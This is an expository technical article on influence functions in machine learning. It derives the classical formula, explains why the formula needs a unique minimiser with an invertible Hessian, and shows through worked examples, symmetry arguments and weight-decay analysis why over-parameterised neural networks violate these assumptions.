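# The Uniqueness Assumption in Influence Functions and Its Failure in Over-Parameterised Neural Networks

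## What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find the observations on which a fitted regression depends most, and machine-learning researchers now use it to trace a neural network's behaviour back to its training data. The method aims to estimate how differently a model trained on N examples would behave if one example were removed and the model were trained again on the other N − 1, without doing the retraining.

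Leave-one-out retraining means removing one training example and training the model again, and researchers usually judge influence estimates by comparing them with the results. Retraining is easy for a regression on a few hundred points. But when a network takes weeks to train, retraining it N times, once for each example, is infeasible. The influence function replaces retraining with a calculation at the weights the model already has.

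### Loss, slope and curvature

Let θ be the list of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training example has a loss ℓ(θ), such as squared error, which is larger the worse the model with weights θ does on that example. The training loss J(θ) is the average of these losses over the N examples, plus any regularisation, which is an added penalty on, for example, large weights. A minimiser is a setting of the weights at which J is lowest, either overall or among nearby settings.

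The gradient ∇ℓ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. At a minimiser of a smooth training loss J, the gradient of J is zero. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, with one row and one column per weight. It describes the curvature of J, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The higher the curvature along a direction, the narrower and steeper the valley around the minimiser.

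The number of minimisers J has depends on its shape. J is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strictly convex if the line stays above the graph everywhere between its ends. This rules out a flat region at the minimum, so J has at most one minimiser. Strong convexity also requires the curvature to be at least some fixed positive number in every direction and at every setting of the weights. The function θ⁴ is strictly convex but not strongly convex, because its second derivative is zero at its minimum, θ = 0. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimiser, and its Hessian is always invertible.

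A measurement m(θ) describes how the model behaves. It can be any number the investigator cares about, most often the model's loss on one test example.

### The formula

An example is either in the dataset or out of it, which leaves nothing to differentiate. The usual remedy, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe as a continuous relaxation, is to fade the example out. Instead of J(θ), consider the perturbed loss

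J(θ) − εℓ(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on the example in question. That example enters J with weight 1/N. So ε = 0 leaves it fully included, ε = 1/N removes it, and the values in between keep it at reduced weight. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, use the same set-up, and give the name response function to the map from ε to the weights that minimise the perturbed loss. Its derivative at ε = 0 is

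H⁻¹∇ℓ,

with the Hessian and the gradient both taken at the trained weights. Removing the example means going a distance 1/N along ε, so the weights should move by about (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ, and a measurement should change by about

(1/N) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

(Many papers increase the example's weight instead of reducing it, and their version of the response carries a minus sign.)

The product is easiest to read from the right. At the minimiser, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, because their average is the gradient of J, which is zero there. If one example counts for less, the gradients no longer cancel, and the weights move in the direction of ∇ℓ, which increases the loss on that example. The larger the example's gradient, the larger the imbalance. Under squared error, an example that the model fits exactly has a gradient of zero, so its estimated influence is also zero.

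The inverse Hessian turns this imbalance into a displacement. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 2 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and ∇ℓ equals 1 along each. The response is then 0.5 along the first weight and 100 along the second. Removing an example moves a weight further when the remaining data constrain it less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, call this constraint the "resistance" of the other training points. The last factor, ∇m, picks out the part of the displacement that affects the measurement m. Even a large displacement has no first-order effect on m if it is at right angles to ∇m.

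Koh and Liang checked that the middle factor, H⁻¹, is worth computing. They trained a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s, then computed influence on a test image of a 7 with and without H⁻¹. Without it, every training 7 appeared helpful to the prediction and every training 1 appeared harmful. That pattern is an artefact, because pixel values are never negative and so the raw overlap between two images is never negative either. With the inverse Hessian restored, many of the harmful training images were 7s that the model treats as unlike the test image.

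The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, so for a network with millions of weights, H is too large to form and invert. Koh and Liang avoid doing so because they need only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector. Iterative methods can approximate this from products of H with a vector, each of which, taken on a single example, requires about as much computation as a gradient. They first find H⁻¹∇m for the chosen measurement, then take one dot product per training example to get that example's influence.

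### The mean of five numbers

The simplest useful example is a model with one weight, θ, whose loss on a data value x is ½(θ − x)². Suppose the training data are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. The training loss is strongly convex, with second derivative 1 everywhere, and its minimiser is the mean of the data, 5.

We can now estimate the mean without the 11. The gradient of its loss at θ = 5 is 5 − 11 = −6. The Hessian is 1, so the response is −6, and multiplying by 1/5 gives a predicted shift of −1.2, from 5 to 3.8. The true mean of the remaining four values is 3.5, a shift of −1.5. The predicted shift has the right sign and is four fifths the size of the true shift.

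The influence function underestimates the change by a fifth because it treats a curve as a straight line. In this problem, the minimiser of the perturbed loss is exactly (5 − 11ε)/(1 − ε), which falls from 5 at ε = 0 to 3.5 at ε = 1/5, where the point is fully removed. The influence function extends the slope at ε = 0 to ε = 1/5, but the curve gets steeper as ε increases.

Estimating the change in a measurement m adds a second linear approximation to the one already made for the parameters. Take m to be the model's loss on a test value of 4. At θ = 5 that loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts a change of −1.2, which would bring the loss to −0.7. A squared error cannot be negative, and the actual loss after removal is 0.125. The error is large partly because the removed value, 11, is an outlier and one of only five values. If the same 11 is placed among a thousand values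 with mean 5, the formula predicts a change in test loss of −0.006, and the exact change is −0.00599. With large datasets this kind of error tends to be small for a single ordinary example. It is not caused by having several minimisers, since the perturbed loss here has exactly one at every ε from 0 to 1/5.

### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

The name "influence function" comes from robust statistics, the study of estimators that a few bad observations cannot badly distort. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied essentially the first derivative of that function to describe how robust the estimator is to small disturbances.

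Regression analysts had a more practical worry, that one odd row of a table might be driving the fit. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how far the least-squares coefficients move when one data point is deleted. He applied it to a published table relating employment in the years 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. After allowing for the expected size of each error, he found that 1956 fitted worst, yet deleting it would have had much less effect than deleting 1951 or 1962. Deleting 1951 alone would have moved the estimate to the edge of its 35% confidence region. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. A bad fit differs from a large influence because the gradient is only one of the factors in the formula.

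Cook could calculate the exact effect of deleting each point without refitting the linear regression. Deleting point i changes the coefficients by the influence-function estimate divided by 1 − vᵢ, where vᵢ is the point's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for points whose input values are more unusual among the data. For the mean of five numbers, every vᵢ is 1/5, so dividing the estimate of −1.2 by 0.8 gives the exact change of −1.5.

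The divisor can matter a great deal. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, observed that his diagnostics of 1977 and 1979, like others of the time, mostly gave a data point a weight of either 0 or 1. He then drew two cases in which deletion has exactly the same effect on the fit, but a slight reduction in weight has quite different effects. From the curvatures he reports, the slope at full weight accounts for 99% of the deletion effect in one case and only 5% in the other. The derivative would therefore make one point look about twenty times as influential as the other. So the influence function can badly underestimate the effect of deleting a high-leverage point, even in linear regression with a unique best fit.

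Between those two papers, Cook and Weisberg published *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), in which they tried to give case-weight diagnostics a sound basis in Hampel's influence curve. By 1986, Cook himself thought this construction might be more of a hindrance than a help. Koh and Liang nevertheless cite the book for the formula they brought to machine learning in 2017.

They first tested the estimates close to the classical setting, using a logistic regression fitted to 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each of these in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They then tested convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, where the theory no longer applies as stated, and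 argued that the estimates remain informative.

Influence functions appeal to interpretability researchers, who try to explain why models do what they do. Much of the earlier work took the trained model as fixed and examined how it gets from an input to an output, whereas Koh and Liang wanted to explain how training data produced the model. An investigator can rank training examples by influence and inspect the documents or images without which, if the estimate is right, the behaviour would have been weaker. Bae and colleagues list several uses of such rankings, including relabelling harmful training examples and making models' predictions fairer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that others have applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters to study how those models generalise.

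All of these uses inherit a condition from regression. Cook's 1977 method assumes that the data determine all the coefficients, and he warned that when a point's leverage reaches 1, the fit without that point is "essentially undefined". For example, suppose a straight line is fitted to five points, four of which share the same horizontal position. The fifth point alone fixes the slope, and the line passes exactly through it. The gradient of the loss at that point is therefore zero, so the influence function predicts that deleting it changes nothing. But without it, a line of any slope through the average of the other four fits equally well. The old line is still one of the best fits, but there are infinitely many others, so there is no single answer to how far the coefficients move.

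In Cook's regressions this was rare, and an analyst could check for it. The later papers exclude it by assumption. Koh and Liang derive the formula for a strictly convex training loss with an invertible Hessian, Bae and colleagues for a strongly convex loss, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues for a loss with a single minimum that training succeeds in finding. These conditions serve to justify using the implicit function theorem, the calculus result that gives H⁻¹∇ℓ. The formula requires a single set of best weights for each small ε, and these weights must change smoothly as ε moves away from zero.

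## Where the derivation needs a unique solution

The derivation of the formula H⁻¹∇ℓ has five steps. More than one of them requires uniqueness, but not always in the same sense.

### The derivation

Let θ* be the trained weights, a minimiser of the training loss J. The first step defines the response to downweighting an example by ε:

r(ε) = argmin over θ of J(θ) − εℓ(θ).

The argmin of a function is the set of points where the function is lowest. Treating r(ε) as one list of weights assumes that this set has exactly one member. If it has more than one, r is not a function and has no derivative.

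The second step uses the fact that a smooth loss has zero gradient at a minimiser:

∇J(r(ε)) − ε∇ℓ(r(ε)) = 0.

The zero-gradient equation is easier to work with than a search for the lowest point, but it also holds at maxima, at saddle points (lowest along some directions and highest along others), and at local minimisers that are not the lowest point overall. All of these are stationary points, and the rest of the derivation follows a stationary point of any kind.

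The third step solves this equation for the weights as a function of ε. The solution usually can't be written down explicitly, so the step relies on the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which a solution exists and is smooth. For example, near the top of the circle x² + y² = 1, each x has exactly one y close by, and that y changes smoothly with x. This fails at the point (1, 0), because each x just to the left has two values of y and each x just to the right has none. The derivative of x² + y² with respect to y is 2y, which is zero at (1, 0) and non-zero at the top.

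For the influence function, write F(θ, ε) = ∇J(θ) − ε∇ℓ(θ). The theorem has three conditions:

- F(θ*, 0) = 0, which holds because θ* is stationary.
- F is continuously differentiable near (θ*, 0), which holds if J and ℓ have continuous second derivatives there.
- The matrix of derivatives of F with respect to θ is invertible at (θ*, 0). This matrix is the Hessian H.

If all three hold, there is a region U around θ* and a range of ε around zero for which F(θ, ε) = 0 has exactly one solution Θ(ε) in U for each ε. This solution equals θ* at ε = 0 and is continuously differentiable in ε, so the solutions form a smooth path through weight space, called a branch. The theorem does not give the size of U or of the range of ε.

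The fourth step differentiates the equation along the branch. By the chain rule,

[∇²J(Θ(ε)) − ε∇²ℓ(Θ(ε))] Θ′(ε) − ∇ℓ(Θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. The fifth step sets ε to zero. The term with ∇²ℓ drops out, leaving HΘ′(0) = ∇ℓ(θ*), and therefore

Θ′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*).

The term that dropped out reappears as soon as ε is above zero, and it caused the response to steepen in the example of the mean of five numbers. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) apply the same derivation to a group of examples removed together, replacing ∇ℓ with the sum of their gradients. They also warn that the derivation alone does not guarantee accuracy at the finite weight that removal requires.

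### Three requirements

A "unique" solution can mean any of three things here. The argmin must be a single point, so that the response is a function. H must be invertible, so that the minimiser is isolated and follows a smooth branch. Retraining must also end on that branch, or the derivative describes a model that removing the example and retraining would not produce.

A unique minimiser does not guarantee an invertible Hessian. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026), a paper on statistical estimation, shows that the minimiser moves continuously as the loss changes, assuming that it is unique and that the search is confined to a closed and bounded region. As the loss approaches its final form, any point where the minimisers accumulate must minimise the final loss. Only one point does, so the minimisers converge to it. To show that the minimiser also moves smoothly, the paper needs the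 further assumption that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the curvature is above zero in every direction.

Without that assumption, the influence function may not exist even if the loss is strictly convex. Let J(θ) = θ⁴ and ℓ(θ) = θ. The perturbed loss θ⁴ − εθ has exactly one minimiser for every ε, the cube root of ε/4. The minimiser is 0.1 at ε = 0.004 and 0.01 at ε = 0.000004. Making the perturbation a thousand times smaller moves the minimiser only ten times less, so the slope of the response at ε = 0 is infinite. The response function is continuous, but it has no derivative there and so there is no influence function. Koh and Liang therefore need an invertible Hessian as well as strict convexity.

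Whether retraining ends on the branch depends on the training algorithm, which the five steps leave out. They contain J and ℓ but no initial weights, order of examples or stopping rule. The same omission matters whenever someone differentiates a minimiser and then trains a network. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses the implicit function theorem to follow a minimiser as the strength of a regularising term varies. The standard way to train networks is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small random batch of data. The paper notes before its proof that "an arbitrary sequence of SGD outputs need not follow this branch."

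### What strong convexity supplies

Strong convexity meets all three requirements, which may be why they are rarely treated separately. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, prove most of what is needed, but for a different purpose. They estimate the hidden penalties that a training procedure imposes on the weights, then check an estimate by retraining with that penalty added explicitly to the loss. They therefore need to know when retraining must recover the original weights.

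A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimiser and an invertible Hessian, so it meets the first two requirements. It has no other stationary point, so any training method that converges to a stationary point reaches the minimiser. Bae and colleagues note that retraining therefore gives the same result whether it starts from the old initial weights or from the trained ones.

Rudoler and colleagues also show that a point's distance from the minimiser of a strongly convex loss is at most the length of the gradient at that point divided by μ, the loss's minimum curvature. This bound also applies to influence. At the old weights θ*, the gradient of the perturbed loss is −ε∇ℓ(θ*), so the new minimiser lies within ε‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖/μ of the old one, where μ is now the minimum curvature of the perturbed loss. For the mean of five numbers, removing the 11 leaves a curvature of 0.8, so the bound is 0.2 ×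 6/0.8 = 1.5, which equals the true shift.

The argument needs less than strong convexity. Rudoler and colleagues show that if a loss is convex and its Hessian at a minimiser is positive definite, that minimiser is the only one. If there were a second minimiser, convexity would make the loss constant along the straight line between them. The curvature along that line would then be zero, which a positive definite Hessian rules out.

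These conditions must hold for the perturbed loss as well as for J, for every ε up to and including 1/N. In the earlier example of a straight line whose slope depends on one of five points, the loss stays strongly convex and the best line does not change as long as that point has any weight. At ε = 1/5 the point has no weight and the curvature in one direction falls to zero, so the response function, which was constant until then, is no longer defined. A small penalty on the squared parameters prevents this by keeping the loss strongly convex even without the point.

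### What survives without convexity

The loss of a neural network is not convex. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examine five assumptions behind influence functions, the first of which is convexity. They observe that earlier analyses used strict convexity both to make the minimum unique, so that the response is a function, and to justify using the implicit function theorem. Their Theorem 1 shows that the implicit function theorem can be applied without strict convexity.

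The theorem assumes that the gradient of the loss is continuously differentiable and that H is non-singular (another word for invertible) at the starting weights θ₀. It does not assume that θ₀ is a minimiser, or even that the gradient is zero there. In the sign convention used here, it concludes that for each small ε there is exactly one point Θ(ε) near θ₀ with

∇J(Θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ(Θ(ε)) = ∇J(θ₀),

and that the derivative of Θ at ε = 0 is H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ₀). The proof is the third, fourth and fifth steps above, with the constant ∇J(θ₀) on the right-hand side instead of zero. The constant vanishes on differentiation.

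By Corollary 1, if θ₀ is a stationary point of J, each Θ(ε) is a stationary point of the perturbed loss. If θ₀ is a local minimiser, all eigenvalues of H are positive, because H is also non-singular. Eigenvalues change continuously, so they stay positive for small enough ε, and Θ(ε) is also a local minimiser of the perturbed loss. The classical formula therefore holds at any local minimiser with a non-singular Hessian, regardless of the loss's shape elsewhere.

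This result guarantees the smooth branch, but it makes the argmin a single point only within the region U. The theorem does not rule out a lower or equally low minimum outside U. Choi and colleagues likewise note that the branch is the unique global minimiser if the perturbed losses are strongly convex everywhere and attain their minima. "Otherwise," they write, "the conclusion is local." One option is to define the minimiser locally. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the perturbed minimiser as the lowest point within a neighbourhood of the trained weights, so that influence belongs to one trained model. The response is then a function again, but it no longer describes the best model that the remaining data allow.

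The theorem also does not guarantee that retraining reaches the branch. Schioppa and colleagues note that even without the convexity assumption, nothing guarantees that retraining from scratch on the perturbed loss would converge to Θ(ε). (A later section covers their study of the training path itself.) Rudoler and colleagues have a similar result for a non-convex loss. A positive definite Hessian makes the minimiser the only stationary point within some ball around it, so retraining recovers the weights if it converges to a stationary point inside that ball. That convergence is the third requirement, and a positive definite Hessian does not ensure it.

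When θ₀ is not stationary, for example because training stopped early, the gradient of J there is some non-zero g. Θ(ε) is then the nearby point at which the perturbed loss also has gradient g. This point exists and moves smoothly with ε, but there is no particular reason to expect a second training run to stop there.

### A loss with two minimisers

A model with a single weight is enough to show all this. Let

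J(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 and ℓ(θ) = θ.

J has equal minima at θ = −1 and θ = +1 and a local maximum at θ = 0. Its gradient is θ³ − θ, and its second derivative is 3θ² − 1, which equals 2 at both minimisers. Since ∇ℓ = 1 everywhere, the response at each minimiser is 1/2.

The stationary points of the perturbed loss solve θ³ − θ = ε. For example, ε = 0.1 corresponds to fully removing one of ten training examples.

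| Starting point | H | Response | Linear estimate at ε = 0.1 | Exact position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (minimiser) | 2 | 1/2 | −0.95 | −0.9456 |
| 0 (maximum) | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1011 |
| +1 (minimiser) | 2 | 1/2 | 1.05 | 1.0467 |

In all three rows, the formula follows its branch to within 0.005, even though J is not convex and does not have a unique minimiser. It is just as accurate at the maximum, where training would not reasonably end, because the second step kept only the condition that the gradient is zero, which holds at maxima as well as minima. The same problem arises at the saddle points of a network, where Schioppa and colleagues believe training usually ends.

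The global minimiser, by contrast, jumps by 2 at ε = 0, where the two wells are equally deep. Any positive ε lowers the right-hand well and raises the left-hand one. At ε = 0.1, the perturbed loss is about −0.102 at the bottom of the right well and 0.097 at the bottom of the left. A negative ε, which gives the example extra weight, does the reverse. The argmin is therefore a single point for every ε except zero, the only value at which the derivation needs it to be. The response function as first defined has no derivative at ε = 0, even though each branch has a slope of exactly 1/2 there.

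The outcome of retraining depends on where it starts. Suppose gradient descent, with small steps, started at −0.05 and took the original model's weight to −1. The influence function predicts that removing the example moves the weight to −0.95. Retraining from −1 ends close to this, at −0.9456. But removing the example also shifts the top of the hump from 0 to −0.1011, so the original starting point of −0.05 now lies on the right-hand slope, and retraining from there ends at 1.0467. The weight moves by about 2.05 instead of the predicted 0.05, even though H is comfortably invertible throughout.

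The branch also ends at a finite ε. As ε grows, the left-hand minimiser and the top of the hump approach each other. They meet at θ ≈ −0.577 when ε reaches about 0.385, and beyond that neither exists. At ε = 0.4 the only stationary point is near 1.16, while the linear estimate from the left-hand well is −0.8. The Hessian is singular where the two points meet, but an investigator who computes it only at ε = 0 gets 2 and cannot tell from that value that the branch ends.

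### Minimisers that are not isolated

Non-convexity alone, then, does not break the local formula. The two wells leave it intact because each minimiser has empty space around it. Now give the model a second weight and let

J(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁² + θ₂² − 1)²/4, with ℓ = θ₁.

The two wells have become a circular trough. Every point on the circle of radius 1 is a minimiser, with others arbitrarily close to it. The Hessian has eigenvalue 2 across the trough and 0 in the flat direction along it.

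Suppose training ended at (0, 1). The last step of the derivation asks for a vector Θ′(0) with HΘ′(0) = ∇ℓ. Here ∇ℓ is (1, 0), which points along the trough, but H sends every vector to one pointing across it, so no solution exists. This matches the behaviour of the perturbed loss, which has no stationary point near (0, 1) because all its stationary points have θ₂ = 0 for any non-zero ε. At ε = 0.001 the minimiser is at about (1.0005, 0), a quarter of the way round the circle. Changing one example's weight slightly tilts the trough, and because the original loss is flat along the trough, even a slight tilt moves the minimiser all the way to the low end.

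A different example can produce the opposite problem. If ℓ = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), downweighting the example widens the trough to a radius of √(1 + ε) without tilting it. The equation HΘ′(0) = ∇ℓ then fixes the rate of outward movement at 1/2 but does not constrain movement along the circle, so it has infinitely many solutions, and the loss gives no grounds for choosing among them.

The same two cases arise in least-squares regression with a quadratic penalty. Rudoler and colleagues show that when the Hessian is singular, the loss either has no lowest value or has many minimisers, which can be reached from any one of them by moving in a flat direction. Selecting a single solution then requires another rule, such as choosing the one with the smallest weights.

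A minimiser that is not isolated always has a singular Hessian. If H were invertible there, the minimiser would be the only stationary point in some small ball around it, so no nearby point could also be a minimiser. The converse is false, since θ⁴ has an isolated minimiser where its Hessian is zero. Kreer and colleagues therefore call classical influence functions ill-defined for neural networks with non-invertible Hessians. How widely this objection applies depends on whether the minimisers of real networks are more like the two wells or the trough, and they are more like the trough in networks with more weights than the data can determine.

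## Why over-parameterised networks have many solutions

A network is over-parameterised if it has more weights than there are constraints from the training data, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. This is the best-known reason why the training loss has no unique minimiser. The architecture can also make different weights compute the same function, however much data there is, and some training losses have no minimiser at all.

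### Counting weights against data

Fitting an example exactly puts a condition on the weights, because the model's output must equal the target. In a model with three weights, one such condition usually leaves a surface of solutions, two leave a curve and three leave separate points. Cooper (2018) proved a general version of this in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. If a network has d weights and b outputs, N examples impose bN conditions. The set of weights with zero training loss is then generically a smooth surface of dimension d − bN, although it may be empty.

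The theorem covers any architecture with more weights than conditions, provided the inputs are distinct and the outputs vary smoothly with the weights. The loss must be the absolute error raised to a power of at least 1, such as the squared error. Smoothness usually depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. The popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not smooth because it has a corner, so it qualifies only if the corner is rounded off. "Generically" means the result may need an arbitrarily small change to the targets.

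The proof collects the bN errors into one function R(θ), so that zero loss means R(θ) = 0. It first assumes that, at every solution, a small change in the weights can change the errors in any combination. The implicit function theorem then gives bN of the weights as functions of the other d − bN, which are free to vary. (The derivation of the influence function had as many equations as weights, so the same theorem left none free.) Sard's theorem shows that the assumption fails only for a negligible set of values of R. If zero is one of them, shifting the targets slightly avoids the problem.

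A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 200 units and one output has 11 × 200 + 201 = 2,401 weights, counting biases. With 100 training examples, the zero-loss set has dimension 2,401 − 100 = 2,301. The set is non-empty if the activation is a suitably smoothed ReLU, because Cooper shows that a network can fit every example when its last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. At each solution, the Hessian has 100 positive eigenvalues, one per example, and 2,301 zero eigenvalues.

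Every example's gradient is zero on this surface because the model fits every target exactly. Removing an example removes one condition and adds one dimension to the surface. The old weights are still a minimiser, as they were for the straight line whose slope depended on a single point, but there are now even more other minimisers than before.

Different minimisers can make different predictions. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, fitted a network to seven points and sampled from its minimisers. All the sampled models passed through the seven points, but their predictions varied widely elsewhere. So a measurement on a test example can depend on which minimiser training finds.

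Cooper's theorem does not apply to minimisers at which some error remains. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) covers these for fully connected networks trained with squared loss, but only if every hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. Such networks have no isolated local minimisers. In the example with 200 hidden units, the Hessian has at least 101 zero eigenvalues at every stationary point. Cooper acknowledges that few practical networks are this wide.

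### Symmetries of the architecture

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Weights related by a symmetry fit any dataset equally well, so this source of non-uniqueness remains even when there are more examples than weights.

Some symmetries are discrete. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, only reorders a sum, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. A minimiser with three distinct hidden units is therefore one of six copies. These copies are separate points, like the two wells in the earlier example, and the permutations produce no flat directions.

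Adding a single unit can turn isolated minimisers into a continuum. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) studied networks that sum the outputs of ReLU units, with every outgoing weight fixed at 1. They trained a "student" network to match a "teacher" with k units, averaging the loss over a Gaussian distribution of inputs. If the student also has k units, it has k! isolated minimisers, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are at least 0.09 at each. If it has one more, it can split a teacher unit with weights w into two units with weights αw and (1 − α)w, for any α between 0 and 1. The minimisers then form a continuum, and the loss is no longer convex even close to a typical minimiser. More data would not make the minimisers isolated again, because the loss already averages over all possible inputs.

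An extra unit can also connect the permuted copies. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes a path between them for smooth activations. The path starts with a spare unit whose outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of a working unit. The working unit's outgoing weights then shift gradually to the spare. The two units have now swapped roles, and the output has stayed the same throughout. Repeating these moves can put the units in any order. In a two-layer network that needs three units, a fourth turns six isolated minimisers into one connected set made of 60 flat pieces.

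ReLU networks have a continuous symmetry even without spare units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) points out that this symmetry exists at every hidden ReLU unit. Each working unit therefore adds a flat direction at a minimiser.

Linear networks have many more symmetries. If a network computes W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves its output unchanged for any invertible matrix M, including rescalings and rotations. A nonlinearity between the matrices breaks most of these symmetries, but Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, argue that it breaks them only weakly. They began with a linear network of 460 weights whose Hessian had 400 zero eigenvalues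 at the minimum, then gradually changed the activation from linear to ReLU. The eigenvalues for the 20 rescaling directions stayed at exactly zero. Nearly all of the other 380 grew with the square of the activation's deviation from linearity, but remained smaller than the eigenvalues that had been positive from the start.

### A model with two weights

The effect of a symmetry is easy to see in the model f = uv, a linear network with one hidden unit whose input is always 1. Give it two training examples, with targets 2 and 0, and half the squared error as the loss. The training loss is

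J(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)² + ½.

The loss is lowest when the model outputs the average target, 1, so the minimisers form the curve uv = 1. This curve comes entirely from the rescaling symmetry, which multiplies u by some number and divides v by it. Counting weights and conditions does not predict the curve. There are two of each, and the conditions contradict each other, so no choice of weights gives zero loss.

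At any point on the curve, the Hessian is

H = [[v², 1], [1, u²]],

with eigenvalues 0 and u² + v². The flat direction is (u, −v), as multiplying it by H confirms: the first entry is v²u − v = v(uv − 1) = 0, and the second vanishes in the same way. The non-zero eigenvalue varies along the curve, from 2 at (1, 1) to 4.25 at (2, ½), even though the model computes the same function at both points. The gradients of the two examples are −(v, u) and (v, u). They cancel, but neither is zero, so downweighting either example does change the best fit.

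Moving along this curve never changes the model's output, whereas moving along the surface in Cooper's theorem can change predictions on new inputs. Flat directions due to symmetry are therefore less harmful for influence functions, because they leave the weights undetermined but do not affect a measurement that depends only on the model's outputs.

### What weight decay removes

Weight decay adds a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. In linear regression, any positive γ makes the minimiser unique. In a neural network, weight decay removes the symmetries that change the size of the weights but leaves those that do not.

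Rescaling changes the size of the weights, and therefore the weight-decay penalty. On a curve of constant uv, the penalty is lowest where u and v have equal magnitude. If γ is between 0 and 1, the two-weight model has exactly two minimisers, u = v = ±√(1 − γ), where the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 − 2γ and 2γ. The previously flat direction now has curvature 2γ, which is only 0.0002 if γ is 10⁻⁴. For a ReLU unit, weight decay likewise selects the scale at which the vector of incoming weights and bias has the same length as the vector of outgoing weights.

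Permutations do not change the sum of squares, so all the reordered copies remain. Rotations do not change it either. Suppose u and v are now vectors with two entries each and f is their dot product. Without weight decay, the minimisers form a three-dimensional surface in the space of four weights. With weight decay, u must equal v and have squared length 1 − γ, but it can point in any direction, so the minimisers form a circle and the Hessian still has a zero eigenvalue. *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018) gives another case, with two 2 × 2 matrices and three training examples, in which flat minima persist for every penalty strength below about 9.9.

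A similar circle can appear in a ReLU network, where rotation is not an exact symmetry. Suppose that at a minimiser with weight decay, one unit is in use and another has all its weights at zero. For any angle t between 0 and 90 degrees, we can multiply the first unit's weights by cos t and set the second unit's weights to sin t times the first unit's old weights. The two units then contribute cos² t and sin² t of the original contribution to the output. These fractions add up to 1, so the network's output is unchanged. The sum of squared weights is also unchanged, so every t gives a minimiser.

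Using a separate penalty strength for each weight would break these ties. *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions* (2023) proves that, for almost any choice of these strengths and any architecture with smooth activations, all stationary points are isolated and have an invertible Hessian. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary weight decay, which uses a single strength for all weights. Even where the theorem applies, the Hessian can still be close to singular.

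The size of a solution set does not always show whether its points are isolated. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) measure size by the smallest dimension at which a random plane is certain to hit the set. For a flat set of solutions, this dimension equals the number of independent conditions on the weights. For any bounded set, such as the minimisers under weight decay, it equals the total number of weights, so a single point and a circle score the same. They regard this as a drawback and suggest more robust variants.

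### Losses with no minimiser

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the model can classify every training example correctly, this loss has no finite minimiser. The network's last layer produces a score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit gets the highest probability. Once the model classifies every example correctly, doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every logit, which raises the probability of the correct class on every example. The loss approaches zero as these weights and biases grow, but no finite values bring it to zero.

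With one weight and one example, the loss might be log(1 + e^(−θ)). This function is strictly convex but has no minimiser. At θ = 10, the loss, the size of its slope and its curvature are all about 0.000045. The Hessian is invertible, so the formula H⁻¹∇ℓ gives a number, but there is no minimiser whose movement it could describe. Weight decay solves this particular problem: with γ = 10⁻⁴, the penalised loss has a unique minimiser near θ = 7.2.

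Weight decay can also create the opposite problem, where no solution exists. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, so the scale of the weights immediately before such a layer has no effect on the output. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) describes this symmetry as ubiquitous. With weight decay, shrinking these weights always lowers the penalised loss, but at zero the layer would have nothing to normalise, so the loss never reaches a minimum. In practice, normalisation layers usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the symmetry only approximate.

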